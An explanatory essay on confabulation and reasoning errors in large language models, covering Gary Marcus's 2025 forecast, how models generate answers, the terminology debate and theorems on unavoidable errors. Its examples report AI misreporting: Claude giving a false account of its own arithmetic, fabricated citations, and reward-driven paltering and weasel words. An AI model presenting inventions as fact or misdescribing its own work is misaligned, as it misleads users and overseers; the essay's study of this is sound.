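# Confabulation and reasoning errors in large language models: the 2025 forecast that they would persist, and the evidence

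## The forecast for 2025 and how language models produce answers

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write fluent text on almost any subject, but some of it is false. They sometimes invent a date, a book title or a court case and present it in the same confident tone as the rest. They also sometimes draw wrong conclusions from facts given in the question. People have argued over whether these faults will go away since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Gary Marcus is one of the best-known people who doubt that they will. He is a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, and he founded a machine-learning company that Uber later bought.

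At New Year 2025, in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus made seventeen forecasts with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. Three of the high-confidence forecasts concern the faults just described. He wrote that "the lack of reliability will continue to haunt generative AI" (systems that produce text, images or video). He then predicted the same for "hallucinations (which should really be called confabulations)" and for "reasoning flubs".

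None of the three has a number in it. Elsewhere in the list he did commit himself to figures: AI would replace less than 10% of the work force, and no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in a bet he had just made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. "Haunt" is a looser word, and a good deal hangs on how one reads it. Nor did Marcus call the faults permanent. Of the weak spots he had been writing about since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, factuality and reasoning among them, he wrote that "AI will presumably solve all of these someday", adding that current techniques had so far fallen short. (In his forecasts for 2026, Marcus counted sixteen of the seventeen high-confidence predictions as correct.)

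Others had predicted that hallucinations would soon be solved. Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Inflection AI, predicted that they would be "largely eliminated by 2025", as Nieman Lab reported, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied, "Bet?" In April 2024 a former Google researcher said the problem would be solvable within a year, according to Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* (2024). In an AFP interview that The Star republished as *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), Marcus said that LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman had offered in 2023 to bet him any sum that hallucinations would be gone in three months, but declined when Marcus named $100,000. This is only Marcus's account of the exchange. Given such forecasts, predicting that the problem would outlast 2025 was less obvious than it may look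 now.

### The models at the turn of the year

Marcus described the field as "surrounded by GPT-4 level models with incremental changes". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had released GPT-4 in March 2023. The programmer Willison (2024) gave a more favourable account in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, counting seventy models from eighteen organisations that ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from users' votes between pairs of answers. Both descriptions fit the facts, since many firms had caught up with GPT-4 and edged past it, but OpenAI had not released a model it called GPT-5.

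In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of a newer kind of model that works through a problem at length before it answers. On the AIME, a fifteen-question mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, OpenAI's ordinary model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). By the end of December DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google had released similar models.

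On 20 December, OpenAI announced o3. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the new models began the "next phase" of AI, as Goldman reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’* (2024). Hardly anyone outside the company could try them, so Marcus put "a possible asterisk" beside o3 in his review of 2024. He made his forecast before he could examine the system most likely to prove it wrong. OpenAI (2025) released a small version, o3-mini, on 31 January, and the full o3 followed on 16 April, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI o3 explained*.

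### From a question to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given all the tokens so far, the user's question included, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary: how likely is this one to come next? After "The capital of France is", nearly all of the probability falls on "Paris". The software then draws one token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. (Operators can sharpen the odds so that the favourite nearly always wins.) For a question q and an answer made of tokens w1 to wn, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

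p(w1 | q) × p(w2 | q, w1) × … × p(wn | q, w1, …, wn−1)

That formula has no term for truth, so the model produces a true answer more often than a false one only to the extent that training has given the true answer a higher probability.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of language at all. It rejects the explanation that writing one word at a time leads a model into sentences it can't finish truthfully, because human speakers also produce one word at a time. There is also evidence that models look further ahead than the next word. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that candidate rhymes were active inside its model Claude before it began the second line of a couplet.

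The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In the first, pre-training, developers feed a neural network (layers of simple computing units joined by adjustable numerical weights) an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network predicts badly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts. The result is a base model, which only continues text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the training text has no labels for true and false, so the network has to approximate the overall patterns of language from fluent examples alone.

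Post-training turns the base model into one that answers usefully. Developers train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm strengthens behaviour that earned a reward. The reward may come from people's ratings of the answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the result is right. At this stage developers can also teach the model to abstain, which means answering "I don't know" or declining to answer.

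Reasoning models such as o1 get additional reinforcement learning, which trains them to write out a long chain of thought before the answer. The model generates the chain token by token, like any other text, but the final answer now depends on the chain as well as on the question. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and forced every line of the riddle to fit. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them, and chose the coffee bean. A longer chain gives a model more opportunity to drop a bad first idea, but it can also become repetitive or irrelevant.

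Web search is provided by software outside the model. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. When a system searches, that software fetches pages and adds their text to the model's input, which the model then uses to compute its next-token probabilities. Without documents or search, the model answers closed-book, using only what its weights retain from training. OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search to anyone with a free account in December 2024, TechRepublic reported, so this was a recent change for most users when Marcus wrote. Search can also introduce errors, because web pages can be wrong. Willison noted that Google Search had described a nonexistent film, "Encanto 2", by summarising an invented listing on a fan-fiction wiki.

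### One birthday

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. The prompt requested a date only if the model knew it. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Errors can begin with the training text. A model that has read enough rarely misspells words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. OpenAI compares this to photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs if someone labels enough pictures, but no program, however advanced, could learn to work out an animal's birthday from its face. If Kalai's birthday is missing from the training text, a base model still learns that a date belongs after "was born on", but it has no basis for preferring the right one.

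Suppose, for simplicity, that the model assigns equal probability to 365 dates and draws one at random. That date has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong, and a wrong date looks just like a right one. Such a spread of probability would also explain why three attempts gave three different answers.

Post-training should shift probability from all those dates to "I don't know", and sometimes it does. In the Claude model they examined, Anthropic's researchers found a circuit that is on by default and leads the model to reply that it lacks the information. A familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan's, activates a competing feature that switches this circuit off, and the model answers. The model declined to answer about Michael Batkin, an invented name, but when the researchers turned on the "known answer" feature by hand, it said quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. The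 same error happens without intervention when the model recognizes a name but lacks the facts about it, and the model then "proceeds to confabulate", in Anthropic's words. The name of a researcher with many published papers but no published birthday would fit this description, though nobody has shown that DeepSeek-V3 failed this way. Anthropic's method also captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

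Long reasoning helps little here, because a birthday cannot be deduced from other facts about a person. At most, it can lead the model to admit that it doesn't know. (OpenAI reports that GPT-5, released in August 2025, hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning, but still hallucinates sometimes.) Web search could find the date if a page lists it, but it could also return the birthday of a different Adam Kalai.

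### Confabulations and reasoning errors

A confabulation is a fluent, specific statement that is false or unsupported but presented as fact. The word is used here for convenience, without assuming that it is better than "hallucination". Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, gives a typical example from his tests of Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The model produced a confident claim that a magnitude 5.6 earthquake had struck Billings, Montana, on 10 February. There had been no such earthquake.

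In a reasoning error, the model has the relevant facts but reaches the wrong conclusion. Early in 2026 a puzzle of this kind spread online: I want to wash my car, the car wash is 50 metres away, should I walk or drive? According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the person who first posted it tried four chatbots, and all four recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash. The models are unlikely to have lacked this knowledge, and in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) present evidence that models often have the knowledge they need. They wrote 1,145 tasks with a similar hidden obstacle. When a model identified the obstacle but went ahead anyway, they asked again without the misleading task and could often elicit the relevant common sense.

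The two kinds of error call for different remedies. Looking up the date would settle the birthday question, but searching for facts about car washes would not help, because the models already had the facts they needed. The line between the two kinds is blurred, and researchers draw it in different places. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Kalai and colleagues call this a hallucination because the answer contradicts the prompt. Under the definitions used here, it is a reasoning error, because the word was in the prompt and the model only had to count the Ds. Marcus's remaining item, reliability, covers both kinds of error and is a stricter standard than avoiding either one. A reliable system is right every time, on repeated and slightly reworded versions of a task, so a model that answers correctly on nine runs out of ten is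 not reliable.

### Three questions to keep apart

Disputes about the forecast tend to confuse three separate questions: whether errors are becoming less frequent, whether they can be eliminated, and whether the models are useful despite them. A falling error rate does not show that errors will disappear, and a theorem that they cannot be eliminated does not show that the models are useless.

OpenAI says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. It also says accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are impossible to answer. These positions are compatible, since a model can avoid errors by declining to answer. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never confabulate, but it would be useless, so developers have to weigh fewer errors against lost usefulness.

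Only measurement can show how common these errors are now, and the result depends on the model, the questions, whether search is on and what the tester counts as a mistake. A proof that some errors must remain doesn't establish whether they occur in one answer in ten or one in a million.

Marcus told AFP, in the interview that The Star republished, that there are "too many white-collar jobs where getting the right answer actually matters". The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, judged that current techniques reduce failures, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. How much these errors limit the systems' use depends largely on who checks the output and how much harm a missed error could do. A programmer who runs all generated code against a good set of tests can tolerate frequent mistakes, because most of them show up within seconds. A nurse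 who reads a drug dose off a screen may have no such test, so even a far lower error rate could be too high.

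## Hallucination, confabulation and the other words proposed

Marcus does not explain in his forecast why he prefers "confabulations" to "hallucinations". By then people had been arguing over the word "hallucination" for nearly two years. Some thought it insulted psychiatric patients. Others thought the wrong metaphor would lead engineers to look for the wrong fix. The choice of words also affects measurement, since two researchers who both report fewer "hallucinations" may have counted different things.

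### From sharper faces to false answers

In computing, "hallucination" originally meant something researchers wanted programs to do. The blog post *Just noise in the neurons* tentatively traces the term to "Hallucinating Faces", a 2000 paper by Baker and Kanade about enlarging small pictures of faces. A small picture lacks the detail of a large one, so the program had to add pixels that would look right on a face. The term was still used in this positive sense in 2023. *Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) mentions a translation system from that year that was meant to "hallucinate" a visual scene whenever its user supplied only text.

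Adding things is usually a fault in a translator. In April 2017 the linguistics blog Language Log described someone feeding Google Translate the same scrap of Japanese script over and over. The English began with "Juice" and "News" and ended in whole sentences that matched nothing in the input, such as "It is a good thing to see and do."

Researchers working on automatic summaries could check the output against a source document, so they defined a hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content" (quoted in Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*). Maynez and colleagues distinguished two types in 2020, and a 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues spread the distinction through the field. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something the source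 cannot confirm. If an article reports that a firm lost three million dollars and the summary says it earned three million, the error is intrinsic. If the summary adds that the founder is Canadian, which the article never mentions, the addition is extrinsic even if it is true.

When a chatbot answers without a source document, its errors can't be judged by faithfulness to one. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 still defined hallucination by its relation to "certain sources", as Pantsar and Fabry (2024) point out in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, but in practice people came to judge answers against facts about the world. Later classifications, such as the one in *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, therefore separate faithfulness errors, which go against the instructions or the source, from factual errors, which go against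 verifiable knowledge. DeepSeek-V3 made a faithfulness error when it miscounted the Ds in a word in its prompt, and factual errors when it gave three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai.

The public picked up the word "hallucination" in 2023. According to *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research*, the New York Times ran an article headed "When A.I. Chatbots Hallucinate", and Cambridge Dictionary chose the term as its word of the year. Meanwhile, researchers were using it more loosely. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers from five leading conferences with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. The rest left room to count a hesitant wrong answer, or even an "I don't know", as a hallucination. The team also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Of these, 23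 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said they had done so in their own work.

### What the two words mean in medicine

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without an object, such as hearing a voice in an empty room or seeing a cat that is not there. Hallucinations occur in schizophrenia and Parkinson's disease, but Pantsar and Fabry note that healthy people have them too, for example after a bereavement.

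A confabulation is a false memory or account that a person gives without meaning to deceive. Doctors see it most often in patients with severe memory loss, including those with dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking and a lack of vitamin B1. Asked about last weekend, such a patient may describe a fishing trip that never took place. He believes what he says, hence the phrase "honest lying", which de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) use in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* They describe one explanation, in which healthy memory checks each recollection against earlier memories and the task at hand, and a person confabulates when this check fails and he gives unchecked recollections as answers.

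Clinicians distinguish provoked confabulation, which occurs when a person is asked for something they cannot supply, from spontaneous confabulation, which occurs in undirected talk. The psychologist Benning (2023), in *“Confabulating” instead of “hallucinating” in ChatGPT and generative AI errors?*, finds counterparts to both in chatbots. A user's request for specific information can provoke a false answer, and other falsehoods appear as the model elaborates. He also distinguishes confabulation from amnesia, in which the person leaves memory gaps unfilled, and from delusion, which is a false belief about the external world.

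People without any memory disorder can confabulate on request. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) collects data this way, by asking people questions they cannot answer and recording what they invent. One answer about the Roth IRA, an American retirement account, included two made-up rules: a flat 15% tax on withdrawals and compulsory payouts from the age of 65. Every term in the answer still belonged to the language of financial regulation.

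Confabulation also has a wider sense, which covers false explanations as well as false memories. *LLMs confabulate not hallucinate*, a blog post from March 2023, gives the example of split-brain patients, in whom a cut separates the two halves of the brain. When an experimenter prompts one half to do something, the patient gives an elaborate but mistaken explanation of why the body is doing it.

### The case for "confabulation"

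That blog post called the point a "minor terminological nitpick". The journalist Benj Edwards argued for "confabulation" in Ars Technica a few weeks later, and *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (Smith, Greaves and Panch, 2023) made the fullest case in a medical journal. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology adopted the word in its Generative AI Profile of 2024. *Hinton's Linguistic Shift* (Smith, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, also favours it, but the article is AI-generated and relies on a social media post, so it is poor evidence of his reasons.

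Advocates of "confabulation" claim that language models perceive nothing, fill gaps in their information with something plausible, and give no sign of having done so. If all three claims are true, "hallucination" is the wrong word for the process and "confabulation" is roughly right.

The claim that a model perceives nothing is hard to dispute if the model takes in only text. Smith and colleagues say that such a model is making things up, not seeing things. Pantsar and Fabry agree on this point and add that producing language is a kind of action, so an error in it can't be a hallucination. But many systems now take in pictures and sound. De Boer and colleagues keep "hallucination" for speech recognition programs such as OpenAI's Whisper, which sometimes writes down words that nobody spoke, especially when the recording is silent or the speaker mumbles. They say these errors resemble hallucinations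 only in function, since Whisper has no experience of hearing. For systems of this kind, the claim that they perceive nothing is true only if perceiving means having an experience, because they do take in pictures or sound.

The claim about gaps fits the birthday example well. Edwards wrote of "a creative gap-filling principle at work". The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater replied in 2024 that this makes false answers sound exceptional, when the model predicts the next token in exactly the same way for true ones. They are right about the sampling, but perhaps not about the rest of the computation. Anthropic's researchers found that in Claude, a familiar name can switch off the default refusal even when the model lacks the facts. This suggests that at least some false answers come from a different internal state than true ones, and that "gap" is a fair name for the missing facts.

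Pantsar and Fabry make a more general objection. They start from conceptual metaphor theory, which treats a metaphor as a mapping from something familiar (the source domain) to something less familiar (the target). A metaphor can fail if the source and target are too unlike, as in "snakes are just big worms", if nobody can work out a mapping between them, or if the source is itself obscure. They think "confabulation" has a problem in both its wide and narrow senses. The wide sense covers dementia patients, young children, hypnotised adults and people explaining their moral judgements, and experts disagree on what these have in common. The narrow sense means seeming to remember an event from one's own past, and a chatbot has no such past.

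Neither half of the dilemma seems decisive. Experts disagree about the exact limits of many useful words. The person who made up tax rules for the Roth IRA was not trying to recall a personal experience, yet this is a standard case of provoked confabulation in the sense that *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* takes from the clinical literature. Pantsar and Fabry have a stronger argument about the purpose of confabulation. People seem to confabulate, largely unconsciously, to make sense of events that matter to them. Nobody has shown that making up a birthday serves a similar purpose for a language model.

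The remaining claim is that the model shows no sign of intending to deceive. That is informative about a patient, because people can lie, but less so about a program that may have no intentions at all. In *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts*, Sariyar (2026) objects that "confabulation" presumes an agent with some stance towards the truth. Smith and colleagues list as an advantage of the word that it does not imply consciousness, but this is hard to reconcile with the ordinary clinical picture of a patient who sincerely believes the story.

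This claim can also be tested without settling what a model believes. Kim and colleagues asked two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, trivia questions in many wordings. When the instructions asked only for an answer, the models were wrong in every version, without once admitting doubt, on 36% of the questions they had initially got wrong. When the instructions also invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share fell to 4%, because the models now admitted doubt at least once on most of those questions. So the missing warning depends partly on what the instructions allow. They don't fully explain it, since the prompt about Kalai's birthday also left DeepSeek-V3 free not to answer.

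Benning also wants the change partly to avoid stigmatising people who hallucinate, and Sui and colleagues report that supporters consider "confabulation" more neutral because healthy people do it too. But healthy people also hallucinate, and confabulation is a symptom of dementia and alcohol-related brain damage. The word may offend fewer people because fewer people know it, and Smith and colleagues count that unfamiliarity as a drawback.

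Smith and colleagues hope the word "confabulation" will be useful as well as accurate. Confabulation often follows damage to the right hemisphere of the brain, so they compare a language model to a left hemisphere working without the right, and a human who checks the model's output to the right hemisphere. A hospital has good reason to check a chatbot's advice whether or not the comparison holds.

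### Fabrication, bullshit and doing without a metaphor

Kim and colleagues cite a study of researchers' preferences in which about 40% chose "fabrication". The term usefully describes the output, such as a reference that does not exist, without implying how the model produced it. But fabrication is a form of misconduct in science, and Sui and colleagues report that people favour "confabulation" partly because it implies no malice. "Fabrication" also does not suit errors in which nothing is invented, such as attributing one person's real birthday to another.

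"Bullshit" comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is indifferent to the truth. A bullshitter doesn't bother to keep track of the truth, as a liar must in order to hide it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater developed the most detailed argument for applying the term to chatbots, and Pantsar and Fabry set out its central distinction. Hard bullshit is intended to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, while soft bullshit is indifferent to the truth without that intention. On this view, ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because either it has no intentions, and so no intention to tell the truth, or it aims to produce convincing text. The idea has spread widely, and *The Polite Liar* (2025) surveys philosophers and social scientists who have taken it up, one of whom calls ChatGPT a "bullshit generator".

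Proponents of this argument accept that the term also covers true statements. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* says that the model is bullshitting "even when it says true things". The term may be useful as a warning to readers to distrust the method and not only the mistakes. But because it applies equally to a right birthday and a wrong one, it cannot name the error or be used to tell whether errors became rarer in 2025.

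The premise that language models are indifferent to truth is also dated. Hicks and his co-authors wrote before OpenAI released o1, and developers now train reasoning models by rewarding right answers. Even if only the developers care about the truth, "indifferent to truth" no longer describes well how such a model came to produce its output.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives the word a narrower meaning that researchers can measure. It counts answers that contain empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims or paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. It found that reinforcement learning from people's ratings consistently increased all four. If training can raise the amount, bullshit in this sense is a matter of degree rather than a fixed property of everything a chatbot writes. The other words miss paltering, because a paltering answer may contain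 no false statement. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) concludes that an empty "I'm sorry" from a chatbot is bullshit only informally, not in Frankfurt's exact sense, because nobody expects an apology to track the truth as an assertion does.

Some writers would rather drop the metaphors. Pantsar and Fabry prefer to speak of mistakes, or of "issues" in the software engineering sense, and ask what would be lost by giving up terms for the mind. Sariyar describes language models as "general cognitive shortcuts", which help people communicate by supplying what a competent participant would plausibly say next. This description explains well why a chatbot is useful for writing a tactful refusal email, but it does not provide a name for the error when the email cites a policy that does not exist. "Mistake" is adequate for many purposes, but it does not distinguish an invented policy from a spelling error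 or a slip in long division.

### Two technical senses that pull apart

Researchers do not always use "confabulation" in the same sense. Farquhar and colleagues reserve it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib under identical instructions, the model sometimes gives the correct protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They exclude consistent errors learned from training text, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. The narrow definition suits their method, semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning and so cannot detect an error that never varies.

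Kim and colleagues use the word in nearly the reverse sense, although Yarin Gal of Oxford is an author of both papers. They begin with a question that the model gets wrong and vary the conditions, with up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five settings for how the software draws tokens. No variant adds a hint. The wrong answer then receives one of three labels:

- semantic illusion, if at least one variant produces the right answer;
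- expressed uncertainty, if no variant produces the right answer but at least one produces an admission of doubt;
- confabulation, if no variant produces either.

The test only approximates whether the model has the knowledge at all, because an untried paraphrase might have worked. Adding variants can only remove questions from the confabulation class, so the measured share is an upper limit.

The two definitions sort the same behaviour differently:

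| What happens when someone asks again | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Some answers are right and some wrong | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| The answers differ, and all are wrong | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same wrong answer comes back every time | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |

(The last two rows assume that the model never admits doubt.)

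Both usages were current in 2026. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* follows the first, describing confabulated answers as arbitrary or mutually inconsistent. The drawback of the broad sense used here is that it covers all three rows, which need different fixes. Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting such errors, seven of which rely on estimates of uncertainty. When the instructions asked only for an answer, these seven corrected, on average, about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged and about 4% of the confabulations. Methods that bring in outside knowledge did better on confabulations, correcting about 20%. The results come from two small models and short factual questions, but rephrasing the question is easy to try before building a search system, since the model may already have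 the answer.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from an old trick question, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Most people say two, though they know it was Noah. De Boer and colleagues use the same question as an example of chatbot confabulation. Under the definitions used here, answering "two" is a reasoning error, as is recommending a walk to the car wash.

Even with a broad definition, people do not always agree on which answers qualify. In a small study, *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar had three cognitive science students label 608 answers from Llama 3.1 8B. On a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, the score was 0.605 for a single annotator's labels and 0.821 for the three combined. The students found confabulations in 59% of the answers, but the researchers had written the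 prompts to provoke confabulation, so the figure does not measure how often the model confabulates in ordinary use.

### A defence of confabulating

Sui and colleagues accept the word "confabulation" but reject the disapproval it carries. They define it as a narrative impulse, a tendency to arrange the available information into a self-consistent story even when there isn't enough of it. They say people do this too when they lack details, and that it helps them communicate and make sense of things. In their view, the same capacity is worth keeping in models for tasks such as creative writing or finding new legal analogies.

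To test this, they trained a classifier to score how story-like a text is, from 0 to 1, and ran it on three dialogue datasets in which others had already labelled the hallucinations. The hallucinated replies scored higher in all three, averaging 0.620 against 0.518 for truthful replies in FaithDial, 0.658 against 0.561 in BEGIN, and 0.655 against 0.638 in HaluEval. More story-like replies also scored higher on a measure of coherence.

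The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. People wrote the original replies in FaithDial, so its large gap concerns human conversation. BEGIN mixes human replies with those of older models such as GPT-2. HaluEval, the only one of the three whose hallucinations all came from ChatGPT, has by far the smallest gap. The link with coherence is statistically significant across about 65,000 replies but accounts for almost none of the variation (a pseudo-R² of 0.004). The more modest point that invention is welcome in some tasks still holds. But the fault defined here requires the model to present the invention as fact, so writing a fictional court case for a novelist who asked for one falls outside it.

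### Five hard cases

When a chatbot supports a medical claim by citing a journal article that does not exist, with plausible authors and page numbers, "fabrication" describes the result exactly, and "confabulation" adds an account of how it came about. "Hallucination" is the least helpful term because it suggests that the model misread a real reference. That would lead someone to look for a fault in the input, when the useful check is to search a library catalogue for the title. If the chatbot gives a different reference each time it is asked, the error is also a confabulation in Farquhar and colleagues' narrow sense, and asking several times would expose it.

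"Hallucination" fits better when a chatbot misreads an image, though plain "misreading" would do. If a user uploads a photograph of a thermometer at 38.5 degrees and the chatbot reports 36.5, the output departs from an actual input. Looking up facts about thermometers would not help, but a sharper photograph might. The case becomes less clear if the picture is so dark that the model falls back on a typical temperature. De Boer and colleagues describe the same thing in Whisper, which writes whatever its training makes most likely when the sound is weak or absent. This is gap-filling, so the distinction between "hallucination" and "confabulation" starts to blur. Changing the picture can show which is happening. If the reported temperature stays at 36.5, the model is relying on expectation rather than the photograph.

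In its oldest technical sense, "hallucination" can include true statements in a summary. If an article describes a flood in Dresden and the summary adds that Dresden is the capital of Saxony, the addition is an extrinsic hallucination because the article does not contain it. Nobody would call it a false memory or a misperception, and Sui and colleagues cite work showing that such factual additions can even improve a summary. Whether the addition is a fault depends on the task. A clerk summarising a witness's testimony must add nothing, while a newspaper reader may welcome the extra information. In the terms used here, the addition is a confabulation only if the task was to keep to the source, since only then does the summary present it as the article's content. A fact-checker would not catch it because it is true, so one has to compare the summary with the article and tell the model to stay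 within the article.

Experts disagree about whether repeating a common myth counts as confabulation. Suppose a model reports that goldfish have a three-second memory because many of the pages in its training text say so. De Boer and colleagues would call the model misinformed, not confabulating, and Farquhar and colleagues also exclude such cases. Under Kim and colleagues' test, the claim is a confabulation if no rewording of the question brings out the truth. It also meets the broad definition used here, because it is false and presented as fact, even though the model filled no gap. The choice of word matters in this case because someone who thinks of confabulation as gap-filling will expect the answers to vary, or the model to show some internal sign of uncertainty, and may find neither. More training text of the same kind would make the error worse. The remedy is to correct the training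 data or to give the model a reliable source along with the question.

In the last case, Claude's answer was correct. In the same work that traced its rhymes and refusals, Anthropic's researchers examined how Claude added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that worked out its last digit exactly, which together gave 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, Claude instead described the method taught in school of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the one, and adding the tens. Anthropic suggested that the model had learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide.

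Of the five terms, "confabulation" best fits Claude's false account of how it added. The account resembles the split-brain cases more than the Korsakoff's syndrome cases, because it is a false explanation of the speaker's own behaviour. "Hallucination" does not fit at all, and "fabrication" sounds too deliberate. A web search would not reveal the error, because the account correctly describes how to add. The researchers had to trace Claude's computation to find out that it had not added that way.

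## Arguments that some confabulation is unavoidable

Since early 2024, several groups have published theorems that appear to prove these errors can never be eliminated, which would guarantee Marcus's forecast for 2025 and every later year. Two of the best known have "must hallucinate" and "inevitable" in their titles. But each theorem depends on conditions that a product such as ChatGPT may not meet. Marcus's pessimism instead comes from his view that the errors are caused by the kind of machine people have built.

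### Facts that appear only once

Statisticians can estimate how likely the next observation is to be of a new kind by counting the kinds they have seen exactly once. Suppose a birdwatcher records the species of 100 birds, and 20 species appear exactly once. The chance that the next bird belongs to an unrecorded species is then about 20 in 100. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

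Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied the estimate to arbitrary facts, which cannot be worked out from any rule, such as who ate a tuna sandwich in which restaurant last Tuesday. Most of their assumptions make hallucination easier to avoid: the training text contains no falsehoods, the world does not change, and each document states at most one such fact. They also assume that false statements about such facts far outnumber true ones, and that the training text gives no hint about which unseen statements are true.

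The remaining premise is that the model is calibrated, in a sense they adapt from weather forecasting. On days when a good forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Likewise, the statements that a calibrated model produces with a certain probability should turn up in real text, on average, with that same probability. Under these premises the following holds with a probability of at least 99%, where n is the number of training documents:

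rate of false statements ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − 7/√n

The singleton rate corresponds to the birdwatcher's 20 in 100. It is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of times that facts of this kind appear at all. Suppose it is 20% for birthdays. A fresh birthday statement from the same source would then concern someone absent from the training text about 20% of the time. A model that imitates the source faithfully has to produce such statements equally often, and it can only guess the dates. (The facts that appeared once are not themselves the trouble, since the model may have stored them perfectly well. They only measure how much is missing.)

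More training text may not reduce confabulation. Kalai and Vempala point out that when a few items are very common and most are rare, the fraction that appears exactly once often stays constant as the amount of text grows.

Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason, however, for errors on facts that follow a rule, such as 572 < 120523, or on facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data. Academic articles probably belong to the second group, because their authors list them on CVs and web pages and several indexes include them. The theorem therefore does not make invented journal articles, perhaps the most notorious confabulation, unavoidable. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models' limited capacity may cause these inventions.

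The formula is also nearly useless for birthdays. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the third term alone is 300 × 1/364, or about 0.82. The bound would allow an error rate of zero unless more than 82% of birthday statements were singletons.

### Why writing is harder than judging

Kalai and colleagues removed most of that slack in 2025 by comparing writing with a simpler task, Is-It-Valid, in which a program classifies a statement as valid or as an error. Half of the test statements are valid, drawn with the same frequencies as in the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier. A statement is classified as valid if the model assigns it a probability above a threshold of 1 divided by the number of possible errors.

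The model's error rate when it writes is tied to its error rate on this test:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement generated by the base model is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the Is-It-Valid test that the same model gets wrong.
- V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. The bars mean "the number of", so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
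- δ is the miscalibration at the threshold. Take every statement to which the model gives more than the threshold probability, and add those probabilities up. Then add up how often the same statements occur in the training distribution. δ is the difference between the two sums.

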